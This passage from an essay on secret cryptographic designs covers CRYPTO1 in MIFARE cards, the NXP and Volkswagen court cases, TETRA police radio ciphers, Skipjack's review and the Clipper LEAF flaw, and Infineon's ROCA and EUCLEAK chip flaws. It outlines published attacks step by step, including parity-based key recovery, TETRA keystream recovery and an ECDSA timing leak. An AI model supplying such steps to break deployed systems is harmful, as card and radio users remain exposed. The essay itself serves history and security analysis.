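| Searching the halves of the register separately | one or two attempts at a reader | under a second |
| Error codes | a card nearby | about 5 minutes |
| Error codes, unlicensed copies | a card nearby | about a second |

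### What a reviewer could have caught

Any competent reviewer would have objected to the 48-bit key. In 1996, a group of cryptographers including Diffie, Rivest and Schneier advised against even 56-bit keys. The Dutch factsheet *Kwetsbaarheden Mifare Classic chips in toegangspassen* describes the short keys as already known when Nohl and Plötz announced their results.

The card's random numbers would have failed a simple test. De Koning Gans and his co-authors requested about 600,000 of them an hour and saw a number repeat at least about four times in that period. If all 32 bits had been random, a given number would have repeated about once in ten months. Although the secrecy may have discouraged researchers, anyone with a programmable reader could have run this test without knowing the cipher. Yet nobody published the result for more than ten years.

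Seeing the weakness in the filter function took more expertise. According to Courtois, Nohl's team did not immediately realise how weak the cipher was, even though they had the circuit. The Radboud group published the fast attack within a year of the first announcement. A specialist could probably have found this attack in the 1990s, since cryptographers had already warned against filter functions that ignore part of the register.

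Better designs were available. Nohl and colleagues calculated that taking random numbers from the cipher's own register would have saved enough space for a 64-bit cipher, which would have made brute force much harder. The Tiny Encryption Algorithm, a published cipher, would have taken about twice as many gates and ten times as long, but it would still have been fast enough for most of the card's uses.

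Courtois suspected that CRYPTO1 was deliberately designed to look stronger than it was. The five small tables in its filter function contain only two different functions, and the chip implements copies of the same function with different arrangements of gates. He put the odds of so few distinct functions at about one in 2^48, but that figure assumes the designers picked each table at random. Engineers routinely reuse parts, and Hitag2 also has only two different functions in its five tables. No document comparable to GEA-1's export requirement has surfaced for CRYPTO1, and Courtois himself wrote that NXP must be considered innocent unless proven guilty.

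### NXP and Volkswagen go to court

Radboud University (2008) told the Dutch government and NXP about its attack in March 2008, withheld the details from the public, and sent NXP the finished paper in June. The researchers planned to present it at a conference in October, but in July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them. According to Computable's *Krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), the judge temporarily forbade the researchers to speak about their work. The university had offered to let an arbitrator decide the publication date, but Computable reported that NXP did not accept.

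In a statement quoted by Out-Law, NXP argued that an attack still took considerable expertise even with the algorithm known, and that ready-made tools would remove the need for it. NXP director Fred Rausch regretted that the paper would appear before the company could take extra security measures, according to DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé* (2008). NXP also said that some customers would need months to change their systems and others years.

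On 18 July the court ruled for the university. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) explains that the judge relied on the right to free expression in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A court may restrict this right only for a pressing social need, which NXP had to demonstrate convincingly. The judge found that the researchers had acted with due care and that the public had a strong interest in learning about the defects, because people could then take measures against them. Silicon Semiconductor quotes the court as saying that any damage to NXP came from "the production and sale of a chip that appears to have shortcomings". This settles who was to blame, but it does little for the transport companies and building owners who had bought the chip in good faith. Their need for the information to protect themselves is the stronger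 argument for publication.

Five years later, an English court ruled the other way in a case about a cipher for car keys. An immobiliser prevents an engine from starting unless a chip in the key proves that it belongs to the car. Researchers had already reconstructed one of the secret ciphers used in such keys, from Texas Instruments, from its inputs and outputs, and others had extracted KeeLoq and Hitag2 from software. Flavio Garcia, who had moved to the University of Birmingham, and two colleagues from the Netherlands then broke Megamos Crypto, which Volkswagen and other manufacturers used. On 25 June 2013, Mr Justice Birss granted a preliminary injunction against their paper. The IPKat's *Can you Tango with a Megamos?* (2013) discusses the decision.

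Neither ruling followed a full trial, and differences between the two cases help to explain the outcomes. The Radboud group had worked out CRYPTO1 from cards and readers, whereas Garcia's team took the Megamos algorithm from the Tango Programmer, a commercial program for making car keys. The judge thought it likely that the program's makers had obtained the algorithm improperly. Garcia's team had told the algorithm's owner well in advance, but according to Motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) they spoke to Volkswagen only much closer to the conference. Volkswagen was willing to accept an edited paper, but the researchers wanted to publish all of it. The judge gave more weight to the security of millions of cars than to the researchers' freedom to publish the details immediately.

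The Megamos paper appeared in August 2015, after the parties agreed to remove one sentence. It described three attacks on the chip's 96-bit key, including one the researchers carried out on several cars in about 30 minutes each. The injunction had kept these attacks secret from the public, including car owners, for two years. But the program containing the algorithm had been on sale since 2009, so criminals could have studied it too.

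The manufacturers were right that installed systems change slowly. According to Meijer and Verdult in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, MIFARE Classic was still the most widely used contactless smart card in the world in 2015, and it still opened doors in ministries, banks, prisons and nuclear power stations. Courtois, who defended the researchers, called it very naive to believe that publishing the flaws would do no harm. But this slowness also weakens the case for a short delay. If customers need years to replace a system, a few more months of silence will protect few of them, and a longer silence removes their main reason to start replacing it. Two years was also far too short to replace the immobilisers in cars that stay on the road for a decade or more. Delay is more useful when the owners of a system have a repair they can install in the meantime. Transport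 companies had a partial repair, since their central computers could look for cloned cards, but this is not possible for a lock that isn't connected to a central computer.

### Hardened cards and their copies

Some of NXP's customers moved to cards with better ciphers. Others bought what Meijer and Verdult call hardened cards, which still used CRYPTO1 and worked with the old readers. NXP made several. Infineon, whose security chips had passed confidential review by certification laboratories, sold a licensed version. The hardened cards had a proper random number generator and no longer sent the encrypted error code. These changes stopped every known attack that needed only a card. Attacks on readers still worked, because the cipher was the same.

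Carlo Meijer, then a student, and Roel Verdult broke the hardened cards in 2015. Their attack requires one of the card's keys, which is rarely an obstacle because most systems leave the factory keys in unused sectors. It works as follows:

1. The attacker logs in to the sector whose key he knows and asks to switch to another. The card replies with a new random number, encrypted under the key he wants, with an encrypted parity bit after each byte.
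2. He XORs the eight encrypted bits of the first byte with its encrypted parity bit. The message bits cancel, much as in Barkan and colleagues' attack on A5/2, and leave only the XOR of nine keystream bits, apart from a fixed inversion.
3. He repeats this until he has seen all 256 values of the encrypted byte, and counts how often the result is 1. This count depends only on the key, so he can discard all keys that would give a different one. On average, about a fifth remain.
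4. He makes similar counts for the second byte, estimating them from incomplete samples. Together with a related test, they leave about 2^30 keys, which he can try on a laptop.

Collecting about 10,000 random numbers took six to twelve minutes, and the computation took another five to ten. The protocol required the cards to send these parity bits, so changing the cards to prevent the attack would have made them incompatible with existing readers. Meijer's thesis of the following year supplied the proofs the paper had left out and corrected several errors in it.

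As in 2008, NXP had about seven months' notice, but this time it did not sue. It met the researchers to discuss the attack and asked them to review a draft letter to customers, in which it acknowledged their work and discouraged further use of MIFARE Classic.

Compatible cards nevertheless stayed on the market. In 2020, Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, whose earlier copies had neither of the two repairs, released a version with new defences against attacks that need only a card. In August 2024, Philippe Teuwen of the French security company Quarkslab reported that this version contained a backdoor. All the cards he examined accepted the same hidden key, and anyone who knew it could recover the owners' keys within minutes. He found another such key in older Fudan cards, and it also worked on some old cards from NXP and Infineon. By then CRYPTO1 had been public for 16 years, but the design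 of the chips that contained it was still secret, and buyers had no practical way to check what else the manufacturer had put in them.

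## TETRA police radio, from secret to published ciphers

NXP went to court to stop researchers from publishing its cipher. ETSI, the standards body behind the GPRS ciphers, also kept its TETRA police radio ciphers secret for more than 25 years, but decided to publish them all after outsiders extracted three from a radio. We can therefore compare what people learned about the same designs before and after publication.

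Terrestrial Trunked Radio, or TETRA, is a standard for two-way radios that ETSI adopted in 1995. "Trunked" means the network assigns free channels automatically, so many groups can share them. According to Midnight Blue, the Dutch security consultancy that extracted the ciphers, more than 100 countries use TETRA, and it is the most common police radio system outside the United States. Ports and airports also use it. Railways and power companies use it to send commands to equipment, for instance to open a circuit breaker in a substation.

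### Secret ciphers in a public standard

ETSI published most of the TETRA standard but not its cryptographic algorithms. TAA1, a set of authentication algorithms, lets radios and the network identify each other and agree on keys. Four stream ciphers, TEA1 to TEA4, encrypt the radio link, and all four take 80-bit keys. ETSI meant TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA1 and TEA4 were for commercial users and export, though hardly anyone adopted TEA4.

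Manufacturers could see the algorithms only if ETSI judged them bona fide and they signed a non-disclosure agreement. They also had to protect the algorithms against reverse engineering. For TEA2, even companies that repaired or destroyed radios needed a licence.

Philips Crypto, a Dutch company, developed TEA1 and TEA2 between January 1996 and February 1997, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment. The other members of ETSI's Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE) then evaluated the ciphers. In Zero Day's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI committee for TETRA, told the journalist Kim Zetter that some SAGE members were from governments and that the TETRA committee of the time did not confer with the designers.

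### Extracting the ciphers from a radio

Midnight Blue started work in January 2021 with a grant from NLnet, a non-profit foundation. Its researchers were Wouter Bokslag, Jos Wetzels and Carlo Meijer, who had earlier broken the hardened MIFARE cards. They bought a Motorola radio and found its software on amateur radio forums. The ciphers in the software were encrypted, and only a protected part of the radio's processor could decrypt and run them.

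In *All cops are broadcasting*, Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023) describe how they got around this protection. A programming error in the command interface let them run their own code on the radio. They still could not read the protected part, but they could make it decrypt data and measure how long the decryption took.

It used the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which looks up values in a table of 256 entries. Lookups are faster when the entry is in the cache, a small, fast memory. The researchers removed the first 32 entries from the cache and then froze it, so looking up any of them took slightly longer.

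When AES decrypts, it XORs each byte of data, c, with a byte of the key, k, before looking up the result. The lookup is therefore slow if c ⊕ k is less than 32. For each value of c, the researchers varied the other bytes at random and averaged the decryption times. In one test, decryption was slow when c was between 32 and 63, so the first three bits of k had to be 001. Doing this for all 16 bytes gave them 48 of the 128 key bits, and a more complex version of the attack gave them the rest.

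Midnight Blue's researchers recovered TAA1, TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3, but not TEA4, which Motorola did not offer for the radio they studied. According to the slides for their 2023 talk, *All Cops Are Broadcasting*, many manufacturers in different countries already had the specifications, so the most capable adversaries probably had them too. An anonymous source had also given TEA1 and TEA2 to researchers at Ruhr University Bochum, who noticed the weakness in TEA1 but did not intend to publish it.

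### TEA1's 32-bit key

TEA1 feeds the ten bytes of its key, one at a time, into a 32-bit register. The keystream then depends only on this register and on public values, so an attacker has to search 2^32 possibilities instead of 2^80. Meijer and colleagues completed this smaller search in 52 seconds on one graphics card.

The researchers recognised the right value by using signalling messages that the network sends four times in a row. Each copy is encrypted with a different keystream, so only the right value decrypts all four to the same text. The attack needs only a radio receiver and also works on old recordings. They could recover the full 80-bit key in another seven minutes by combining results from three channels.

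Midnight Blue called TEA1's key reduction a backdoor. Cees Jansen, who worked on TEA1 at Philips, disagreed. Crypto Museum's *TETRA:BURST* (2023) reports that he said ETSI had required the short key and the designers had not disguised the reduction. Gert Roelofsen, a former member of the ETSI expert group, said the government had known about it for 30 years. Anyone with the specification could see the reduction, whereas GEA-1's weakness was hidden in the relations between its registers.

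But customers did not have the specification, and ETSI advertised an 80-bit key. Zetter asked Murgatroyd why nobody had told customers the real strength, and he answered that the algorithms were private. An ETSI spokeswoman said that manufacturers knew and could have advised their customers. The insiders therefore knew TEA1's real strength, but secrecy kept that knowledge from the people who relied on the cipher.

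Murgatroyd said that TEA1 could not have been exported with 80 bits of real strength, and he thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. There are good reasons to doubt that this is the whole explanation. *TETRA Algorithm set B* (Bokslag and Wetzels, 2024) puts the limit for freely exportable ciphers at 40 bits, and a 40-bit key would have taken 256 times longer to search for. Midnight Blue's attack found the key in 12.5 hours on a laptop from 1998. ETSI could also have met a 32-bit limit by openly giving TEA1 a 32-bit key.

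### Errors in the clock, the login and the identities

The other flaws appear to be mistakes. Murgatroyd acknowledged that the researchers had found three vulnerabilities that ETSI had not known about.

The most serious one concerns time. TETRA's ciphers combine the key with a frame counter, so that every message gets a different keystream. The counter repeats after about 23 days, by which time the operator should have changed the key. But radios take the counter from the base station's broadcasts, and these carry no proof of origin. An attacker with a stronger signal can set a radio's counter back and make it use an old keystream again. To decrypt a message that the network sent earlier, he does the following:

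1. He sets the radio's counter to just before the time of the recorded message.
2. He sends five-bit messages, trying all 16 values of the first four bits. The radio acknowledges only one, which reveals four bits of keystream.
3. He repeats this for ten consecutive frames. He now has enough keystream to send a longer message with a checksum, in pieces.
4. He makes the message one bit longer than the keystream he knows and guesses that the next keystream bit is 0. If the radio acknowledges the message, he was right. If it stays silent, the bit is 1.
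5. He continues bit by bit until he has the whole keystream, and XORs it with the recording.

This attack works with every TEA cipher, however strong. Meijer and colleagues carried it out against their Motorola radio with a modified base station, but did not show that they could overpower a real network's signal.

Two more flaws are in TAA1. A radio and the network each calculate a session key as the XOR of two halves. The same function produces both halves from the radio's secret key, a number from the network and a random challenge, but one half uses the network's number backwards and each half uses a different challenge. A false base station can choose a number that reads the same in both directions and send, as its own challenge, the one it expects from the radio. The halves are then identical and cancel out, leaving a session key of zeros. Predicting the radio's challenge was feasible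 because the Motorola radio generated its random numbers from its clock alone.

The other weakness is in how TETRA encrypts the identity of each radio. An attacker who has seen three identities in both plain and encrypted form needs about 2^40 steps, or 16 seconds on a graphics card, to find the secret that protects all of them. Criminals could use this to detect an approaching police unit.

Murgatroyd argued that all the flaws apart from TEA1's short key were in the protocol, which was public. He was right about the counter flaw, which anyone could have found by reading the standard, but the two flaws in TAA1 became apparent only to people who had the secret algorithms. Nobody published the counter flaw for more than 25 years. Meijer and colleagues suspect that the secret ciphers had discouraged people from studying TETRA at all, and the equipment was also hard to obtain.

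### ETSI's defence and its vote to publish

The researchers told the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre about the flaws in December 2021 and announced them publicly in July 2023. Dutch guidelines allow six months for flaws in hardware, but the researchers gave the operators and manufacturers more time because repairs were complicated and many users were hard to reach.

ETSI (2023) responded by calling TETRA one of the world's most secure and reliable radio standards. Schneier on Security's *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (2023) quotes a spokesperson who denied that the findings related to "any backdoors" and said export rules determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier replied that this was the definition of a backdoor.

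By then ETSI had developed three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, and planned to keep them secret as well. Murgatroyd told Zetter that governments had strongly recommended this for national security reasons. He conceded that ETSI could decide on its own to publish the ciphers, and he did not know why it had not done so. He also called obscurity "a way of maintaining security" and said that he knew of no attacks on TETRA. However, someone who records TEA1 traffic and decrypts it later leaves no trace, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none have occurred.

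In October 2023, three months after this interview, about 30 ETSI members agreed unanimously to publish all seven ciphers and the authentication algorithms. The Critical Communications Review's *ETSI Releases TETRA Algorithms to the Public Domain* (2023) gives the official reasons. Secret algorithms had been common practice in the early 1990s, but public ones such as AES now protected governments and critical infrastructure, and open scrutiny could reveal flaws before a cipher was widely used. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* also credits criticism from researchers, customers and some of ETSI's own members. Midnight Blue had already released TEA1 to TEA3, so the vote mattered mainly for TEA4 and the three new ciphers, whose specifications ETSI published in 2024.

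### What outsiders found in TEA3

Midnight Blue had noticed that TEA3's S-box, which replaces each byte with another, is oddly not one-to-one. Two inputs give the same output, and one possible output never occurs. The repeated value and the missing one differ in a single bit, which suggests a copying error. Murgatroyd asked British government cryptographers, who told him that the repeated value did not weaken the cipher. Another cryptographer told Zetter that it "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and expected a published attack within a year.

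Nine academics, including Alich and Askeland, examined TEA3 in detail and found another peculiarity. The cipher's 80-bit key register behaves like two 40-bit registers, one feeding into the other. It therefore repeats its sequence after roughly 2^40 steps, though a register of this size could run for about 2^80 steps before repeating. Their paper, *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Observations on TETRA Encryption Algorithm TEA-3*.

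They could not turn this into an attack on the real cipher. An attacker could recover about three quarters of all keys faster than with the best general methods if the frame counter had at least 32 bits, but it has only 29. The choice of S-box did not seem to matter, since the register behaved much the same with S-boxes from well-known ciphers. Their best alternative, a form of linear cryptanalysis, would need about 150 billion gigabytes of keystream and save almost no work over a brute-force search.

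So far, the British government cryptographers appear to have been right. But they gave no reasons, and TETRA's users could not tell whether the advice was honest, because the agency might have wanted to listen to foreign police. Anyone can now check the academics' calculations. The academics also found a mistake in ETSI's published specification of TEA3 and could correct it because they had Midnight Blue's reverse-engineered code.

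### TEA2 and the new ciphers

Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in TEA2's design, and Alich and colleagues chose to study TEA3 first. The published specifications also showed how strong the remaining ciphers could be at best:

| Cipher | Intended users | Key length | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEA1 | commercial, export | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| TEA2 | European emergency services | 80 bits | no reduction known |
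| TEA3 | emergency services elsewhere | 80 bits | no reduction known |
| TEA4 | commercial, export | 80 bits | 56 bits |
| TEA5 | successor to TEA2 | 192 bits | no reduction known |
| TEA6 | successor to TEA3 | 192 bits | about 183 bits |
| TEA7 | successor to TEA1 | 192 bits | 56 bits |

TEA5 to TEA7 use Rijndael, the public cipher behind AES, but first mix the key with the frame counter using an S-box that takes four key bits at a time. In TEA7, so many different keys produce the same result that only 56 bits of strength remain, as in DES. Bokslag and Wetzels presented a practical attack on TEA7 in December 2024. TEA6, like TEA3, has an S-box that is not one-to-one, but losing nine of 192 bits is harmless.

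ETSI has openly stated TEA7's real strength. But it published the design only after finishing it, and the deliberate weakening remained. Bokslag and Wetzels also found that the new standard still lacks a cryptographic check that messages are genuine.

### The secret layer on top

Midnight Blue advised TEA1 users to add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to another. Murgatroyd said British users already did this. But the end-to-end systems were secret too. TCCA, the industry association, wrote the recommendations for them, and manufacturers showed their products only under strict non-disclosure agreements.

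Midnight Blue therefore extracted one such system, from a radio made by Sepura. Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that one of the system's encryption options used AES with a 128-bit key but reduced the key to 56 bits. An attacker could also insert their own voice into an encrypted conversation without knowing the key, and the recipients could not tell it from a real call. Midnight Blue examined only this product, but believes others have similar problems because Sepura seems to have followed TCCA's recommendations closely.

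The same research found problems with the 2023 fixes. Manufacturers had changed their radios to reject suspicious jumps in the frame counter, but Midnight Blue showed that attackers could still recover keystream. Some operators had started to use TEA3 alongside TEA1. On such a network both ciphers share a network key, so an attacker can recover the key from TEA1 traffic and use it to decrypt TEA3 traffic. GSM had the same flaw because its ciphers shared a session key.

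### What users can do

| Flaw | Advice in 2023 | Findings in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting the frame counter | update the radios, change keys often | the update does not stop the attack |
| TEA1's short key | add end-to-end encryption or treat calls as public | one end-to-end option has only 56 bits |
| Session key of zeros | update the radios | no change reported |
| Weak encryption of identities | move to the new authentication standard, TAA2 | no change reported |

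Moving from TEA1 to a stronger cipher is difficult. ETSI reserved TEA2 for European emergency services, and export rules limit who can buy TEA3. An operator that gets permission has to update or replace every radio, switch TEA1 off completely and then change all the network keys. Until then, a network that runs both ciphers remains exposed. Operators that mainly transmit data can instead send it through an ordinary encrypted connection, such as a virtual private network, which relies on public algorithms.

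Murgatroyd said that work on the new standard began in 2019. ETSI released it in October 2022, and manufacturers had the new ciphers from about March 2023. Zetter suggested that products would take another three or four years, but Murgatroyd expected them sooner. Operators will then have to buy and install them. Manufacturers will not update all older models, and according to Meijer and colleagues, a network stays vulnerable to the frame counter attack until its operator has updated or replaced every vulnerable radio.

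## Secret designs reviewed by outside experts under confidentiality

ETSI's own expert group evaluated the TETRA ciphers. Confidential review by outside experts is more independent than such internal review. The NSA tried using outside reviewers for Skipjack in 1993, and chip manufacturers do something similar whenever they apply for a security certificate.

### Five reviewers for Skipjack

In April 1993 the American government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls and other unclassified communications but let police with legal authority decrypt them. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, later described the chip in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* as a drop-in replacement for a DES chip. Its cipher, Skipjack, had 32 rounds and an 80-bit key, and the NSA classified the design as secret.

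The government promised that respected outsiders would examine the cipher and report publicly. NIST invited eleven experts, who had to obtain a security clearance, and six declined. The other five were Ernest Brickell of Sandia National Laboratories, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, Stephen Kent of BBN Communications, David Maher of AT&T and Walter Tuchman of Amperif. Not all of them were fully independent, since Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers and Maher was working on an AT&T telephone that contained the chip.

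Brickell, Denning and colleagues met NSA staff for three days in June, worked separately for nearly four weeks, met again for three days in July, and published their interim report on 28 July. In *SKIPJACK Review* (1993), they acknowledged that a full evaluation would have taken many man-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. The designer explained the reason for every feature, and the head of the NSA's evaluation team told them that dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many for at least a year.

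The reviewers also did some tests of their own, with NSA staff helping to program and run them:

- They checked on an NSA supercomputer that the output looked random and did not correlate with the key or the message. Martin Hellman, the critic of DES, had suggested some of the tests.
- Denning analysed the structure and concluded that differential cryptanalysis would not beat a brute-force search.
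- They looked for weak keys, and for the symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key, and found neither.
- They compared Skipjack with ciphers that the NSA used for classified data.

The outside experts who reviewed Skipjack concluded that there was no significant risk of it being broken by brute force for 30 to 40 years, and no significant risk from any faster attack. They also found that its strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

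The reviewers based their first conclusion on a calculation. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the cost of breaking Skipjack will take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES. The reviewers treated DES as safe because nobody had demonstrated a break. But Diffie and Hellman had already given reason to doubt its safety with their estimate for a key-search machine, so the comparison was less reassuring than it sounded.

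Even with the third conclusion, the reviewers said the design had to stay secret because publishing it would reveal NSA design techniques and let people build compatible devices without police access. The secrecy therefore protected the government's interests rather than the users' messages, and Skipjack could satisfy Kerckhoffs's second rule while remaining classified.

### The flaw outside the review

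Police access depended on a piece of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF):

1. Every chip had its own permanent key. Two government-appointed agents each held one part of it.
2. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key. It added its identity number and a checksum, encrypted everything again with a key common to all the chips, and sent the result as the LEAF.
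3. The police could remove the outer encryption and read the identity number. The two agents would then supply the parts of the permanent key, which unlocked the session key.

According to a description that Perry Metzger discussed on the Cypherpunks mailing list in June 1994, the LEAF consisted of a 32-bit identity number, the encrypted 80-bit session key and a 16-bit checksum. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid LEAF, but it could check only the checksum. It did not have the other chip's permanent key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the right session key.

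A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 random strings will pass. A user can test random strings on his own device until one passes, then send it instead of the real LEAF. The other chip will decrypt the call, but the police will find only a meaningless identity number and key. If each test takes 50 milliseconds, roughly the time a prototype needed for one encryption, the search takes just under an hour on average.

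Blaze (1994) published this and other ways around the LEAF in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. He had tested a prototype card called Tessera as an unpaid volunteer, and worked out by experiment how the checksum behaved, without access to the classified design. AT&T pointed out that the Clipper chip in a telephone generated its LEAF in real time and gave the user no access to it. An hour's delay would also be a much greater nuisance before a telephone call than before an email.

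NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had known a user could defeat the access feature but had accepted this because it would take "substantial time and trouble". If so, they had found the weakness but left the public to learn of it from Blaze. The five reviewers had received a briefing on the LEAF in June 1993 but left the wider system, parts of which were still unfinished, to a later report. The flaw threatened the government's access to calls, which was the whole purpose of the Clipper chip, but not users' privacy.

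### What outsiders found in 1998

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) posted *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*. After several hours of work, they could break a 16-round version of the 32-round cipher faster than by brute force. They thought this might mean the cipher did not have a large safety margin.

Later work supported the reviewers. In *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, which first appeared in 1999, Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005) attacked a version of Skipjack that lacked only the first or the last round. Unlike ordinary differential cryptanalysis, their new method looks for differences that can never occur.

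Skipjack divides each block into four 16-bit words. If two messages differ only in the second word when they enter round 5, no key can make them differ only in the first word after round 28. The starting difference means their fourth words must be identical after round 16, but working backwards from the final difference shows that those same words would have to be different.

The attacker collects pairs of messages that could fit these differences and works out which keys would have produced the impossible combination. He rules out those keys, leaving about an eighth of the total, and tries the rest one by one. This takes about 2^78 steps, a quarter of the work of a brute-force search, and more than two billion gigabytes of memory. With the last round restored, ruling out each key would take at least as much work as 2,000 trial encryptions, so trying the keys directly would be much quicker.

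The reviewers' conclusion that nothing beats brute force therefore held, but only by one round. Biham and his colleagues also found that removing three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations let them break all 32 rounds in seconds on a personal computer. The NSA may have known precisely how much strength the design needed, or it may have been lucky. The reviewers had not published how many rounds anyone could break, so the public could not judge the security margin before 1998.

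Outsiders made mistakes as well. Lars Knudsen, Matt Robshaw and David Wagner published attacks on up to 28 rounds of the cipher, but in 2001 Granboulan found that several of them did not work. He could check the attacks because both they and the cipher were public.

The Skipjack review was a fairly good result for confidential review, since five people reached a correct verdict on the cipher in about five weeks. But they relied heavily on the NSA's own work, which was sound. It is much less certain that they would have noticed if that work had been flawed.

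### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

Infineon, a German company, is one of the largest makers of secure chips for passports, bank cards and computers. It sells them with certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. An evaluation works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer writes down what the product protects and against what kind of attacker.
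2. It hires and pays an accredited laboratory, and gives it samples and confidential documents.
3. The laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It scores each attack by its difficulty, including how much the attacker has to know about the design.
4. A certification body, such as the German government's BSI, supervises the laboratory, checks its findings and issues the certificate.

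The test for vulnerabilities has five levels. Smart card chips normally have to pass the fifth, which assumes a very capable attacker. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024), who tests secure chips at the French company NinjaLab, calls these evaluations tedious and extremely time-consuming, and the laboratories that perform them highly skilled.

### ROCA and the recognisable primes

The usual way to find the two large primes for an RSA key is to pick random numbers and test each until one is prime, but this is slow on a smart card. Infineon's library saved time by constructing numbers that were more likely to be prime. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that its primes all had the form

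p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

where M is the product of the first few dozen primes, and k and a are random. Since 65537 is itself a prime and not one of the factors of M, no power of it shares a factor with M. The result is therefore never divisible by any of the small primes, and the card needs fewer tests.

The flaw is easier to see with a smaller M, such as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210. A large prime can leave 48 different remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12 of them. The primes 227 and 257 leave two of these 12, 17 and 47, and their product, 58,339, leaves another, 169. Anyone can therefore test whether a public key might come from the library, even without knowing the key's primes. With M = 210, many unrelated keys would also pass the test, but with the real M for a 512-bit key, the probability that an unrelated key passes is about 1 in 2^154.

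The same structure makes the keys easier to factor. A 256-bit prime from the library contained only 99 bits of randomness. An attacker who guesses a knows the remainder of p and needs only k, which he can find with a method by Don Coppersmith, the former DES designer. The full M leaves far too many values of a to try, so the researchers reduced the number of possible remainders by leaving out some of M's factors, keeping just enough for Coppersmith's method to work. In the miniature, dropping the 7 leaves four remainders instead of 12.

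| Key length | Guesses at most | Time on one processor core | Cost of renting computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^19 | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 2^29 | 97 days | $76 |
| 2,048 bits | 2^34 | 141 years | $40,305 |
| 3,072 bits | 2^99 | 3 × 10^25 years | out of reach |
| 4,096 bits | 2^55 | 1 billion years | out of reach |

These are the worst cases, and the average is half as much. An attacker can also divide the work among many computers.

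Nemec and colleagues had neither the library's source code nor its compiled code. They generated many keys on Infineon's cards, exported the private keys, and noticed that the primes left some remainders more often than others. This looked odd to them because they had already studied keys from many other manufacturers. Once they understood the structure, they could find affected users from public keys alone.

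The library had been in use since 2012 at the latest. The researchers reported the flaw to Infineon in February 2017 and to the public in October. CRoCS, their research group in Brno, wrote in its announcement, *Public disclosure*, that Microsoft, Google and several computer makers had already released updates or advice. But many cards kept the library in read-only memory, so nobody could repair it.

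Estonia was badly affected, because its citizens use their identity cards to sign documents, run companies and vote online. Nemec and colleagues looked up about 130,000 citizens and found vulnerable keys for 55% of them, and for all 4,414 of the e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) they checked. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that Estonia blocked the cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new certificates in a nationwide programme. Officials found no evidence of misuse. Breaking a key cost about $20,000 on average, so forging one important person's signature was affordable, but forging thousands of votes would have been very expensive. Estonia had published the source code of its voting servers in 2013, but this could not reveal a flaw in the cards.

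### EUCLEAK and the arithmetic that took too long

Seven years later, Roche found a flaw in another part of Infineon's library, which makes signatures with ECDSA, a standard method based on elliptic curves. For every signature, the chip picks a new secret number k and calculates

s = k^−1 × (h + r × d) mod N

Here d is the private key, and h, r, s and N are public. An attacker who learns k for a single signature can solve for d, the only remaining unknown.

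The chip has to calculate k^−1, the number that gives 1 mod N when multiplied by k. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which consists of repeated divisions. If N is 31 and k is 7, the chip divides 31 by 7, getting 4 with remainder 3. It then divides 7 by 3, getting 2 with remainder 1, and 3 by 1, getting 3. Anyone who knows the quotients 4, 2 and 3 can work backwards to 7. Infineon's divisions took longer when the quotient was larger, so their timing revealed information about the quotients.

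To protect k, the designers had the chip first multiply it by a random 32-bit number, so the timings revealed only the product. But an attacker can try all four billion possible multipliers and see which one leads to the right private key.

Roche measured the timings with an electromagnetic probe next to the chip. He first studied a programmable card with a similar chip, partly by having it verify signatures, which uses the same division routine on numbers that are not secret. He could therefore compare the signal with the known input. He then extracted the private key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to websites. To clone one, an attacker must have the device for a few minutes, open it, and then spend up to a day on computation. Roche stressed that using an affected YubiKey was still safer than using none.

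The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for about 14 years. In slides for a later talk, Roche (2025) listed 77 certification reports for 18 chips, as well as 27 smaller updates to certificates. Either a multiplier as long as k or a routine that always takes the same time would have fixed the flaw. Infineon corrected its library, and Yubico, the maker of the YubiKey, released new firmware. As far as Roche knew, however, the oldest family of chips, which accounted for 41 of the 77 reports, had no corrected version.

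### Why the evaluators missed the flaws

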